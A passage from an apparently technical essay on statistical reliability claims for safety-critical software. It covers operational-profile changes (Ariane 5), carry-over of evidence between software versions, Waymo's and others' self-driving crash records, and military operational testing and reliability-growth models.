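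Half a million hours without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the sensor fails at most about once in 167,000 hours. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the claim was wrong by a factor of about 500. The sensor's software stayed the same throughout. The daily heat and the new chips were changes in its surroundings, although an engineer would naturally think of the chips as part of the sensor.

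In their 2015 paper Ladkin and Littlewood set out much stricter conditions. Besides an identical profile, perfect failure detection and a constant probability of failure, they want engineers to show that

- the program, as it runs on the real hardware, gives an output that depends only on its current input, or can be treated as if it did;
- it starts each run from a defined state, or someone recognises every run that doesn't and leaves it out of the count;
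- no failure has gone uncounted because another failure hid it;
- no unnoticed feature of the surroundings has affected the record.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program that had no use for location. Its developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals and were sure it had none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Even an extremely long service history from places with a good signal might not have revealed this, and nobody would have thought to compare the signal at the old and new sites.

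Ladkin and Littlewood also consider a customer who wants to use an operating system in a safety function because it has run for 100 million hours without failure. One run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrived in between, with its timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice. They conclude that the numbers would be valid only if exactly the recorded sequences came up again, which they find implausible. This condition is stricter than the mathematics requires, because the formula needs only that the old and new inputs come from the same distribution. Two people dealing from well-shuffled packs may never deal the same hand, yet their hands come from the same distribution. Their doubt is still justified in practice, because when nearly every input is unique, comparing the old record with the new one cannot show that the distribution is the same. The customer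 needs some other reason to believe it.

Pooling hours across copies of a program causes a related problem. Daniels and Tudor observe that a million copies running for an hour each produce the same total as one copy running for a million hours, but the million copies provide no evidence that the program will run for a second hour without failing. How long a program runs between restarts is part of its operational profile, as Ladkin's sensor shows. This also matters outside factories, since Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that industry was pressing strongly for commercial and open-source software to be accepted in safety-critical systems based on its service history.

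Specialists who defend statistical methods are cautious too. Peter Bishop published a paper in 2002 on rescaling reliability bounds to a new profile. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, part of a mailing-list discussion of these arguments, Bishop (2013) wrote that it is tricky to show that two environments are the same, and unclear whether anything can be claimed if they differ.

### Ariane 5

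A well-known case of software failing in new surroundings is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. This system was practically the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software.

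The fault was in a routine that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that after a late hold in the countdown the crew could restart without repeating a 45-minute alignment. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

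One of the routine's variables depends on horizontal velocity. The software converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow when converted. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer, after reasoning that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number became too large, and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit, which ran identical software on the same readings, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position.

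Daniels and Tudor use Ariane as an example of a small change in operational profile with catastrophic results. One participant in the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* argued that Ariane disproves the assumption behind reliability statistics. Another replied that the old and new inputs did not overlap at all, so the case does not meet a condition of the method and cannot refute it.

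The inquiry's findings support the reply. If one flight counts as one use, every Ariane 5 flight on the planned trajectory would reach velocities that no Ariane 4 flight could reach in the same period, so the total variation distance between the two profiles is 1, the maximum, and the bound allows any failure rate. The change looked small to engineers because it involved one variable in a unit that otherwise did the same job.

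The reliance on past use was informal, and the board did not describe anyone calculating a failure rate from the Ariane 4 flights. Testers had checked the unit against physical conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but never against the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units, partly because the project believed the units were already fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated them.

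This failure would have happened on every such flight, and a single ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed it. When the investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory, it failed in the same way. The European Space Agency accepted the board's recommendations. Its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists remedies that include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

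### Keeping a claim after the profile moves

The board also criticised the unit's specification for not stating the limits on its use. Had the specification listed the velocities that the software could handle, somebody might have noticed that Ariane 5 exceeded them. Developers can also restrict a system to a defined domain, such as certain streets, below a certain speed, in dry weather. Only exposure inside the domain then counts as evidence. If 220 million of a car's 275 million clean miles were driven inside the domain, the bound on its death rate rises only from 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

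Restricting a car to a domain works if the car or its operator notices in time that it is leaving the domain, and if the people who defined the domain knew which conditions mattered. The developers of the program that failed under jamming would not have listed satellite signals. Even with the restriction, the proportions of different conditions inside the domain can change. Ladkin's sensor failed without leaving its specification, because conditions that used to be exceptional had become routine.

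When the proportions of situations change, the tester should reweight by keeping the measured failure rate for each type of situation and replacing the old frequencies with the new ones. Here is an invented example for a system tested over a million uses.

| Weather | Share of uses in the test | Failures per million uses | Share of uses in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10 | 50% |
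| Rain | 9% | 100 | 30% |
| Snow | 1% | 1,000 | 20% |

The overall rate in the test was 9 + 9 + 10 = 28 failures per million uses. In the new place it should be 5 + 30 + 200 = 235, more than eight times as high. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the bound would have allowed a rate of 40%. Reweighting gives a much tighter estimate because it uses what the tester knows about each kind of weather.

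However, the new estimate depends mostly on a small part of the test. Snow accounts for 85% of the predicted failures, but the test included only 10,000 uses in snow, with ten failures, so the failure rate in snow is uncertain by about 60% either way. Each type must also cover the same conditions in both places. If the test snow was light powder and the new snow falls on ice, the rate of one failure per 1,000 uses no longer applies.

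A rougher version needs no separate failure rates. If no situation has become more than k times as common, the overall failure rate cannot have risen more than k times, since every term in the sum has grown by at most a factor of k. Snow has become 20 times as common, so the rate in the new place is at most 20 × 28 = 560 per million. Unlike the total variation bound, this rule can still support a claim about rare failures. If a car's death rate was below 1 in 100 million miles and no situation has more than doubled in frequency, the rate is still below 2 in 100 million. But the tester must be sure that even dangers that arise once in a million miles have not more than doubled. If a situation never arose in the old profile, no k exists for it and the rule cannot be used.

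Testers who don't know what the new proportions will be can bound the failure rate separately for each type of situation. With 20 types, they could require 2,995 failure-free uses in each, or 59,900 in all. A system that fails more than once in 1,000 uses in any one type would have at most a 5% chance of passing, so a pass supports the claim of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence for every mixture of the 20 types. Testers will usually have to stage the rarer types. If snow makes up 1% of uses, for example, waiting for 2,995 uses in snow would take about 300,000 uses.

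A situation outside the list has no measured rate to reweight or bound. The safe course is to assume that the system always fails there, which gives

new failure rate ≤ Σ q(s) u(s) + q₀

where u(s) is the bound for each listed type and q₀ is the total frequency of everything not on the list. For the car that meets something new once in a million miles, q₀ alone is about 92 times the human death rate. The true figure in the example was nine times, but no quantity of old miles could have told a tester so. An assessor with grounds for expecting the car to cope can enter them as a prior belief, which is how Bayesian methods treat carry-over to a new city.

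Testers can sometimes measure q₀ easily by studying the new surroundings before the system arrives. (Novel behaviour by the system itself is a separate matter.) If they record 3,000 independently sampled situations at the new site and find none outside the list, they can conclude with 95% confidence that q₀ is at most about 1 in 1,000, without running the system or judging any of its answers. A few weeks of temperature readings from the new plant would have shown Ladkin's supplier the daily heat. Ariane's engineers needed no recordings, since they already had the planned trajectory.

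For road deaths, q₀ has to be around 1 in 100 million miles, which requires 300 million miles of driving. Recorders in ordinary cars with human drivers might cover that distance, but somebody would still have to pick out the unfamiliar situations. The recorders would also miss any influence that nobody had thought to record. For example, the developers whose program stopped when the assessors jammed the satellite signal had not thought to record that signal.

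## What a fleet's past miles say about the version now on the road

Ladkin's sensor and Ariane's guidance unit ran unchanged software in new surroundings. Companies that run self-driving cars also change the software several times a year, but each publishes a single fleet record that pools the miles and crashes of many cars over many versions. Under Littlewood's rule, a program counts as new after every fix, so only the current version's miles are evidence about that version, and a fleet would start again from zero at each release. Keeping some of the old evidence requires carry-over, the use of evidence about one version or place to support a claim about another.

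### From version A to version B

Zhao and colleagues worked out what carry-over is worth. Version A has driven a certain distance without a death, and the developer replaces it with version B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that B's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and holds two beliefs:

- with confidence θ, A's death rate is no higher than the developer's target ε, which is 100 times lower than the human rate;
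- with confidence φ, B's death rate is no higher than A's.

Conservative Bayesian inference then looks for the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. That prior puts all its probability on three cases.

| Case | Version A | Version B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | Just meets the target | Just meets the target | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both bad | Slightly worse than human drivers | Slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − θ |
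| Update ruins a good car | Nearly perfect (one death in 10¹⁵ miles) | Slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − φ |

The assessor's two doubts may not overlap, so the prior probability of the first case is 100% minus both doubts. With θ = 90% and φ = 80%, the doubts are 10% and 20%, which leaves 70%.

After a clean miles on A and b clean miles on B, the confidence in B is C = G / (G + H + K), where

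G = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(a + b))

H = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b))

K = (1 − φ) × e^(−pb)

Each term is the prior probability of a case multiplied by the chance that that case would produce the clean record. A's miles shrink H, but a does not appear in K because a nearly perfect A would have a clean record anyway. Only B's own miles can provide evidence against the possibility that the update ruined the car.

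Suppose θ is 90% and A has driven 69 million miles without a death, exactly enough to support the claim for A itself.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles B needs if A has driven none | Clean miles B needs after A's 69 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million.) A's 69 million miles therefore reduce the miles B must drive by 69 million if the assessor is certain about the update, by 60 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and by only 17 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

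B needs far more miles than A did, even though the assessor is 80% sure that B is no worse, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the target and stated no such belief about B. The two beliefs together guarantee only 70% confidence that B meets the target. Zhao and colleagues think it unwise to discard the old evidence for this reason, though they suggest comparing the results with and without it.

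A longer clean record on A helps only up to a point. With φ at 80%, B's requirement falls to about 161 million miles when A has driven about 360 million, then rises by one mile for every 99 further clean miles on A. Once A has driven 3.7 billion miles without a death, B needs 194 million, the same as if A had never driven. A car that only just meets the target would kill somebody about once in 9 billion miles, so a clean record of several billion miles is somewhat more likely if A is nearly perfect. This raises B's requirement because the least favourable prior pairs a nearly perfect A with a bad B. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. For an assessor who is 99% sure of the update, B needs no miles of its own once A has driven 93 million, and needs some again only after A has driven about 14 billion.

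If θ and φ add up to 100% or less, confidence in B is zero, however far both versions drive. If half of a class passed mathematics and half passed physics, it is possible that nobody passed both. Likewise, an assessor who is 50% sure that A meets the target and 50% sure that B is no worse than A has not ruled out that B misses the target in every case. With the weak 10% belief about A that Zhao and colleagues use elsewhere, the assessor would need to be more than 90% sure that B is no worse than A to have any confidence in B.

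The worst case for using the old version's miles as evidence about the new one is an update that makes the car about ten million times more dangerous. An assessor who can rule that out should state this as a further belief. Suppose the assessor is certain that the new version, B, is at most k times as dangerous as the old version, A. If B is worse than human drivers, whose death rate is p, then A's death rate is above p/k, and driving A for a miles without a death is as hard as driving B for a/k miles without one. With k = 10, 275 million clean miles on A count as 27.5 million on B. Assuming that B is at most k times as dangerous is much weaker than assuming it is no worse, and engineers may find it easier to defend, but they still have to justify it from their knowledge of what changed.

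### Stating a belief about the new conditions

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the assessor a direct belief about the new conditions as well as the old ones. In their example, a car keeps the same software and stays in the same city as autumn and winter give way to spring and summer. The assessor is 80% sure in each season that the car fails in fewer than one driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The claim is that the car's failure rate in summer is below 1 in 1,000.

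After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% if the car has no winter record and about 89.9% if it has 1,000 clean winter scenarios. In this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add little.

These confidences seem too high for a worst case, because one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. The exchange rate is roughly the same under that prior, with 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones. In both calculations the old winter evidence counts for less than a fifth as much as the same number of summer scenarios, even though the assessor is 90% sure that conditions have become no harder.

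Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes other researchers' methods for handling them. A 2022 method lets an assessor who believes a change was an improvement use safe operation before the change as evidence of safety after it. A 2024 method adds prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when the new version has driven very little. All these methods require the assessor to put a number on their confidence in the change. In the calculations above, lowering that number, φ, from 99% to 80% adds about 158 million miles to the driving the developer must do.

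### Miles per version

Without carry-over, a simple calculation shows how much a fleet can demonstrate about each version:

miles per version = miles per week × weeks between releases

95% bound on the death rate = 3 / miles per version, if nobody has died

Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. Assuming a new software release every two weeks, each version would cover about 8 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the upper bound on the version's death rate would be 3 / 8,000,000, or 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, about 34 times the human rate. With a release every 11 weeks, each version would cover 44 million miles, and the bound, also without a death, would be about six times the human rate. A fleet of this size would have to run one version unchanged for 69 weeks without a death to show, by the failure-free test, that it is as safe as human drivers.

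A larger fleet accumulates miles proportionally faster. With a release every two weeks, Waymo would need to drive about 137 million miles a week to reach RAND's 275 million per version. A developer can also release less often to give each version more miles, but then known faults stay on the road longer.

### Waymo's published record

Waymo regularly updates a web page of its crash data. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

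| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentage reductions. The intervals, like Waymo's own, use the standard method for counts of independent events. Even 8.8 serious crashes would be 15% of the human figure, so chance does not explain the difference.

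The human benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Two peer-reviewed studies, both with Waymo's participation, used these methods at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The current total is nearly five times that of the later study. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

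Waymo's total mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes a car that never changes and has no fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its other evidence includes a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

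Waymo acknowledges that its record combines many software releases, and explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It adds that recent miles make up a large share because the fleet has grown. Subtracting one published total from the next gives a rough check on recent versions. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes through March, after just over 220 million miles, and the June page lists 82.1% after 271.3 million. Allowing for rounding, and assuming the same methods, the reduction for April to June alone must be between about 80% and 85%, so the versions on the road in those months were about as good as earlier ones at avoiding injuries.

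The miles of a single version give much less information about severe crashes than about minor ones. The table below shows how many events would be expected in 8 million miles at the rates above, with the national death rate in the last row.

| Events in 8 million miles | At the human rate | At Waymo's pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 30 | 5 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 1.7 | 0.09 |
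| Deaths | 0.09 | Not published |

A version that injured people as often as human drivers do would have practically no chance of finishing its two weeks with only five injury crashes. A version that caused serious crashes as often as human drivers do would finish without one about 19% of the time, and a version that matched the human death rate would finish without a death 92% of the time. So Waymo can check each version's injury rate within weeks, but for deaths it has to rely on carry-over from earlier versions.

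### New cities

Carry-over between cities depends on the same kind of belief, and Waymo's figures show how well it would have served in the past.

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

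An assessor who took Phoenix as city A and assumed that no other city would be worse would have been wrong about Los Angeles, where the injury rate is about 50% higher. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. San Francisco and Atlanta also have higher rates than Phoenix, although Atlanta's is based on only about seven crashes. But the assumption that no city would be more than twice as bad as Phoenix would have held everywhere. Human drivers' rates vary by a factor of 3.4 across these cities and Waymo's by 1.7, so the software seems less sensitive to location than people are. This is good evidence that safety carries over to a modest extent, at least for injuries and among cities of this kind.

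For severe crashes, a small record from one city still has to be combined with records from other cities. Waymo has had no serious-injury crash in Atlanta. A fleet with the human crash rate would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance, but it would still have about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, none of which is in the five-city record. Denver is the hardest case because of its snow. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data, including its miles in Phoenix, nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow.

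### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating reports of Waymo cars that drove past such buses. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, which in practice meant updating their software. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, an article on CarComplaints, the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The miles driven before the August release came from software outside the recall. The school year also began in August, so the cars met many more school buses at about the time the new software arrived.

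NHTSA said that Waymo had repaired every affected car by 17 November (Insurance Journal, 2025). Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the Austin school district had already counted five incidents in November after the updates (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). Cameras on Austin's buses recorded another on 19 December, bringing the city's total for the school year to at least 22 (The Independent, *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*).

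The immediate cause of one later incident was a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. A software update could not have corrected the assistant's answer, so a claim about the cars' behaviour near school buses must also cover the people who assist them.

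The fix did not work at first. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars later in 2026 because most of the incidents occurred after the date when Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations miss violations that nobody sees or reports, and schools close for the summer.

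The fault was common enough to measure. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, the test for a rate of one wrongful pass in 1,000 would need 2,995 encounters without a violation, or about ten days of driving. The failures were hard to recognise. No car hit anyone during the violations, so none of them appeared in the injury statistics, and much of the evidence came from the school districts' cameras. The pooled injury record remained as good as ever during those months.

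### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla's safety reports give the miles its customers drive per crash with driver-assistance software switched on, and compare them with an average for all American driving. The driver is expected to take over when the software makes a mistake, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. The miles also come from many versions and from wherever customers choose to use the software, which for the older Autopilot system is mostly highways. Fatal accidents are about half as common per mile on interstates as on American roads overall, so this mix of miles makes the software look safer against the national average.

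Waymo advises against using a national benchmark, because crash rates vary so much between places, and against reporting miles per crash, because equal gains in that figure can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by a quarter. Waymo's format is better on both points, and outsiders can check the results because the company publishes its crash list and mileage. But both companies pool data from different versions, so neither format gives the crash rate of the current one.

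In 2023 Cruise, then owned by General Motors, reported that over their first million driverless miles its cars had been in fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers would have been. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision.

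The comparison may well have been right about ordinary collisions. But a million miles without a particular kind of accident shows only that it happens less than about once in 330,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Cruise's average contained no information about how the software would behave with a person under the car, and the pooled record of any young fleet has similar gaps.

### What a coarse log hides

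Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor cannot always make up for the detail missing from a pooled record by being cautious with what remains. They consider a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while coarser ones record only that the monitor failed.

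In one example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in 9 billion, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. The log's level of detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, which happens once after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions. An assessor with a detailed log then needs about 10¹³ further clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one with a coarse log would calculate that roughly a thousandth as many are enough. If the assessor has no grounds for thinking that even a good monitor occasionally makes both kinds of mistake, a detailed log shows that no amount of clean running will restore the confidence.

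A good monitor's few failures might nearly all be false alarms. In that case, a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, and a missed danger suggests that the monitor is bad. A log entry that records only "failure" could refer to a harmless false alarm, so the worst case calculated from it is not the real worst case. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into kinds and using the lowest.

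A log without version labels has a similar weakness. Suppose ten versions each drive 8 million miles and have 54 injury crashes between them, which matches Waymo's pooled rate. If the crashes are spread evenly, every version is much safer than human drivers. If 30 of them belong to the latest version, that version has injury crashes as often as human drivers do. The pooled rate is the same in both cases. Salako and Muhammad say that developers could in principle log every decision with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. They add that their own results apply only between significant updates.

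### The release process

Fleet operators have a good reply to the objection that old miles were driven by old versions. A developer that has put many versions through the same checks and had few crashes overall has shown that the checks work. Waymo makes a similar argument. It assesses each candidate release against acceptance criteria, and treats good results on the road as grounds for confidence that the same process will give similar results in new areas. It also points out that researchers pool several manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems to find their overall effect.

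The unit of evidence is now a release instead of a mile. If future releases come from the same process as past ones, the pooled crash rate is a fair estimate of the average over many future releases, which is what matters to a city deciding whether to admit a fleet for ten years. The pooled rate is also direct evidence for φ, the confidence that an update does no harm. The calculations for versions A and B used only an assumed value of φ.

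*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a method for calculating the worst-case probability that software will handle its next few demands correctly, given its record and some partial beliefs. Each release can be treated as a demand. Suppose an assessor has inspected the developer's process and is 90% sure that it lets through at most one bad release in 100. Before any releases, the worst-case chance that the next one is bad is 10.9%. After 50 good releases, it is 1.1%, and the chance that the next ten are all good is at least about 90%. For the same record, Littlewood and Strigini's rule, which assumes no knowledge of the process, gives about a 2% chance that the next release is bad.

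This calculation requires sorting the past 50 releases into good and bad. That is feasible for injuries, since a version driven 8 million miles has about five injury crashes if it is good and about thirty if it is bad. It is not feasible for deaths, because most versions would have none even if they were as dangerous as human drivers. Fifty versions with no deaths in 8 million miles each add up to 400 million miles. That supports a claim about their average death rate, but a few of them could still be very dangerous.

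The variation between releases therefore matters too. Suppose one release in 20 has ten times the usual crash rate. The average is then only 1.45 times the usual rate, which may still be far below the human rate, and it will look steady from year to year. But there is a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten releases will be this bad, and the bad releases cause about a third of all crashes. Passengers who ride during a bad release face ten times the usual risk, even if their average risk over many years is much lower.

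The argument also holds only if the next release resembles the earlier ones. Correcting one routine is different in kind from adopting a new software architecture or thoroughly retraining the learned components, which Zhao and colleagues treat as significant updates with their own failure rates. Waymo is now fitting the sixth generation of its system to a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which it was still testing in July 2026 with a specialist on board. A long series of small updates to the fifth generation in sunny cities contains few examples of such a change.

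Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, including a separate argument about change over time. In it, the developer has to show that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the tools and procedures for making changes are sound. The developer also has to answer a list of reasons to doubt each claim. This evidence can justify treating the next release as similar to the last, which mileage alone cannot do.

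In the school-bus case, Waymo's release process approved the August 2025 software and then the update meant to correct it, and violations continued after both. The process has an excellent record if a bad release is one that injures more people than human drivers do, but it approved two bad releases in about three months if a bad release is one that passes stopped school buses. A good record therefore supports confidence in later releases only for the kinds of failure that were counted.

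## Operational testing and reliability growth when the system is updated during the test

Waymo updates its cars while they carry passengers, so outsiders can only try to divide up the record afterwards. The American armed forces instead try to fix the version of a weapon before they test it. New equipment goes through operational testing, in which real users operate a production-like system under realistic conditions. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, contrasts this with developmental testing, which checks whether a system can meet its design requirements. A radio may reach its specified range on a test bench but be useless to soldiers who cannot set it up in the dark.

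### What operational testing requires

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews the test plans of major programmes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists what a plan must provide, including production-representative test articles, realistic missions carried out by users, coverage of the conditions and threats users will face, and enough data for a credible judgment. Simulations need separate evidence that they match reality.

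These requirements help the test meet the assumptions of a reliability demonstration. A production-representative article is, as nearly as possible, the system that troops will later receive. Real users on realistic missions make the test's operational profile similar to that of later use. Testers also have to control the configuration by recording exactly which hardware and software is on test and approving every change, so that it is clear which system the results describe.

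The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing and Saab are building for the US Air Force, shows how much test time the first requirement can exclude. By autumn 2024 Boeing had flown two prototypes for 548.5 hours, and DOT&E had decided to leave all of those hours out of its final evaluation. The aircraft that the Air Force ordered has a redesigned wing and tail, and DOT&E also listed major differences in the escape, oxygen and electrical systems and the flight control software. The prototypes continued to fly in 2025, but DOT&E did not change its decision. Boeing could still use the flights to find and fix problems, but the hours do not count as exposure for a claim about the final aircraft.

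Many programmes do not meet the rules. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E rated testing adequate in 16 of its 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of the lower ratings included test articles that did not represent the systems troops received, and early fielding without operational testing. The office also judged 13 systems for suitability, which includes reliability, and found three suitable. Over the previous nine years it had found about half suitable, though 13 is a small sample.

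Pressure to move faster may make this worse. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the drive to field weapons quickly risks outpacing DOT&E's oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E plans to use data from a system's whole life, including contractor tests, developmental tests and early use by troops. That would provide much more exposure, but it would come from many versions, so testers would need a rule for deciding which hours still count.

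### Acceptance rules

A demonstration test plan fixes in advance how long the test will last and how many failures the testers will accept. Every plan carries a risk of accepting a bad system and a risk of rejecting a good one. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, a system with a mean time between failures of μ passes a test of T hours that allows c failures with probability

P(pass) = Σ e^(−T/μ) (T/μ)^k / k!, added up over k = 0, 1, …, c

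Suppose an army wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a radio averages at least 100 hours between failures. Under each plan below, a radio that averages exactly 100 hours has a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows how often a radio that averages 300 hours would pass.

| Failures allowed | Hours of testing | Chance that a 300-hour radio passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 37% |
| 1 | 474 | 53% |
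| 3 | 775 | 74% |
| 5 | 1,051 | 86% |

The shortest test rejects nearly two out of three good radios, so a manufacturer who wants to pass it reliably has to build a radio far better than the requirement. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good radios without raising the army's risk.

### What a modification does to the count

All these plans assume that nobody changes the radio during the test. Suppose the army chooses the 775-hour plan, and the radio fails four times in the first 500 hours. Two of the failures come from the same software fault, which engineers then correct. The radio runs for the remaining 275 hours without a failure. Whether it passes depends on how the testers score the record.

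| Scoring rule | Record | Mean time between failures supported at 95% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 4 failures in 775 hours | 85 hours | Fail |
| Strike out the two corrected failures | 2 failures in 775 hours | 123 hours | Pass |
| Count only the corrected radio | No failures in 275 hours | 92 hours | 25 hours short |

Striking out the corrected failures because their cause is supposedly gone treats the correction as certain to have worked and to have done no other damage, and the test was too short to show either. Counting all the failures and test time is usually cautious if the change helped, but misleading if it did harm. Counting only the corrected radio's results follows Littlewood's rule that a program after a fix is a new program. An assessor who can justify a belief about the fix may keep part of the old record with the Bayesian carry-over method.

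Restarting the count can also mislead if testers do it without limit. Suppose a radio averages 100 hours between failures and none of the fixes improves it. The testers start again after each failure and stop once the radio runs for 300 hours without one. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the radio will eventually pass, after about 1,900 hours of testing on average. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts and require a longer failure-free run when it allows more of them. With up to ten attempts, requiring 530 failure-free hours keeps the overall risk of accepting this radio below 5%.

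### The growth curve

During development, engineers test a system until it fails, fix the cause and test again. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth. Growth models use the times between past failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

The standard curve in military work is the Crow-AMSAA model, which the statistician Larry Crow developed at the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity in the 1970s. It gives the expected number of failures by total test time t as

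N(t) = λ t^β

The parameter λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), and its inverse, t / (β N(t)), is the current mean time between failures. For a test that ends at time T after n failures at times t₁ to tₙ, the usual estimate of β is n divided by the sum of the values ln(T/tᵢ).

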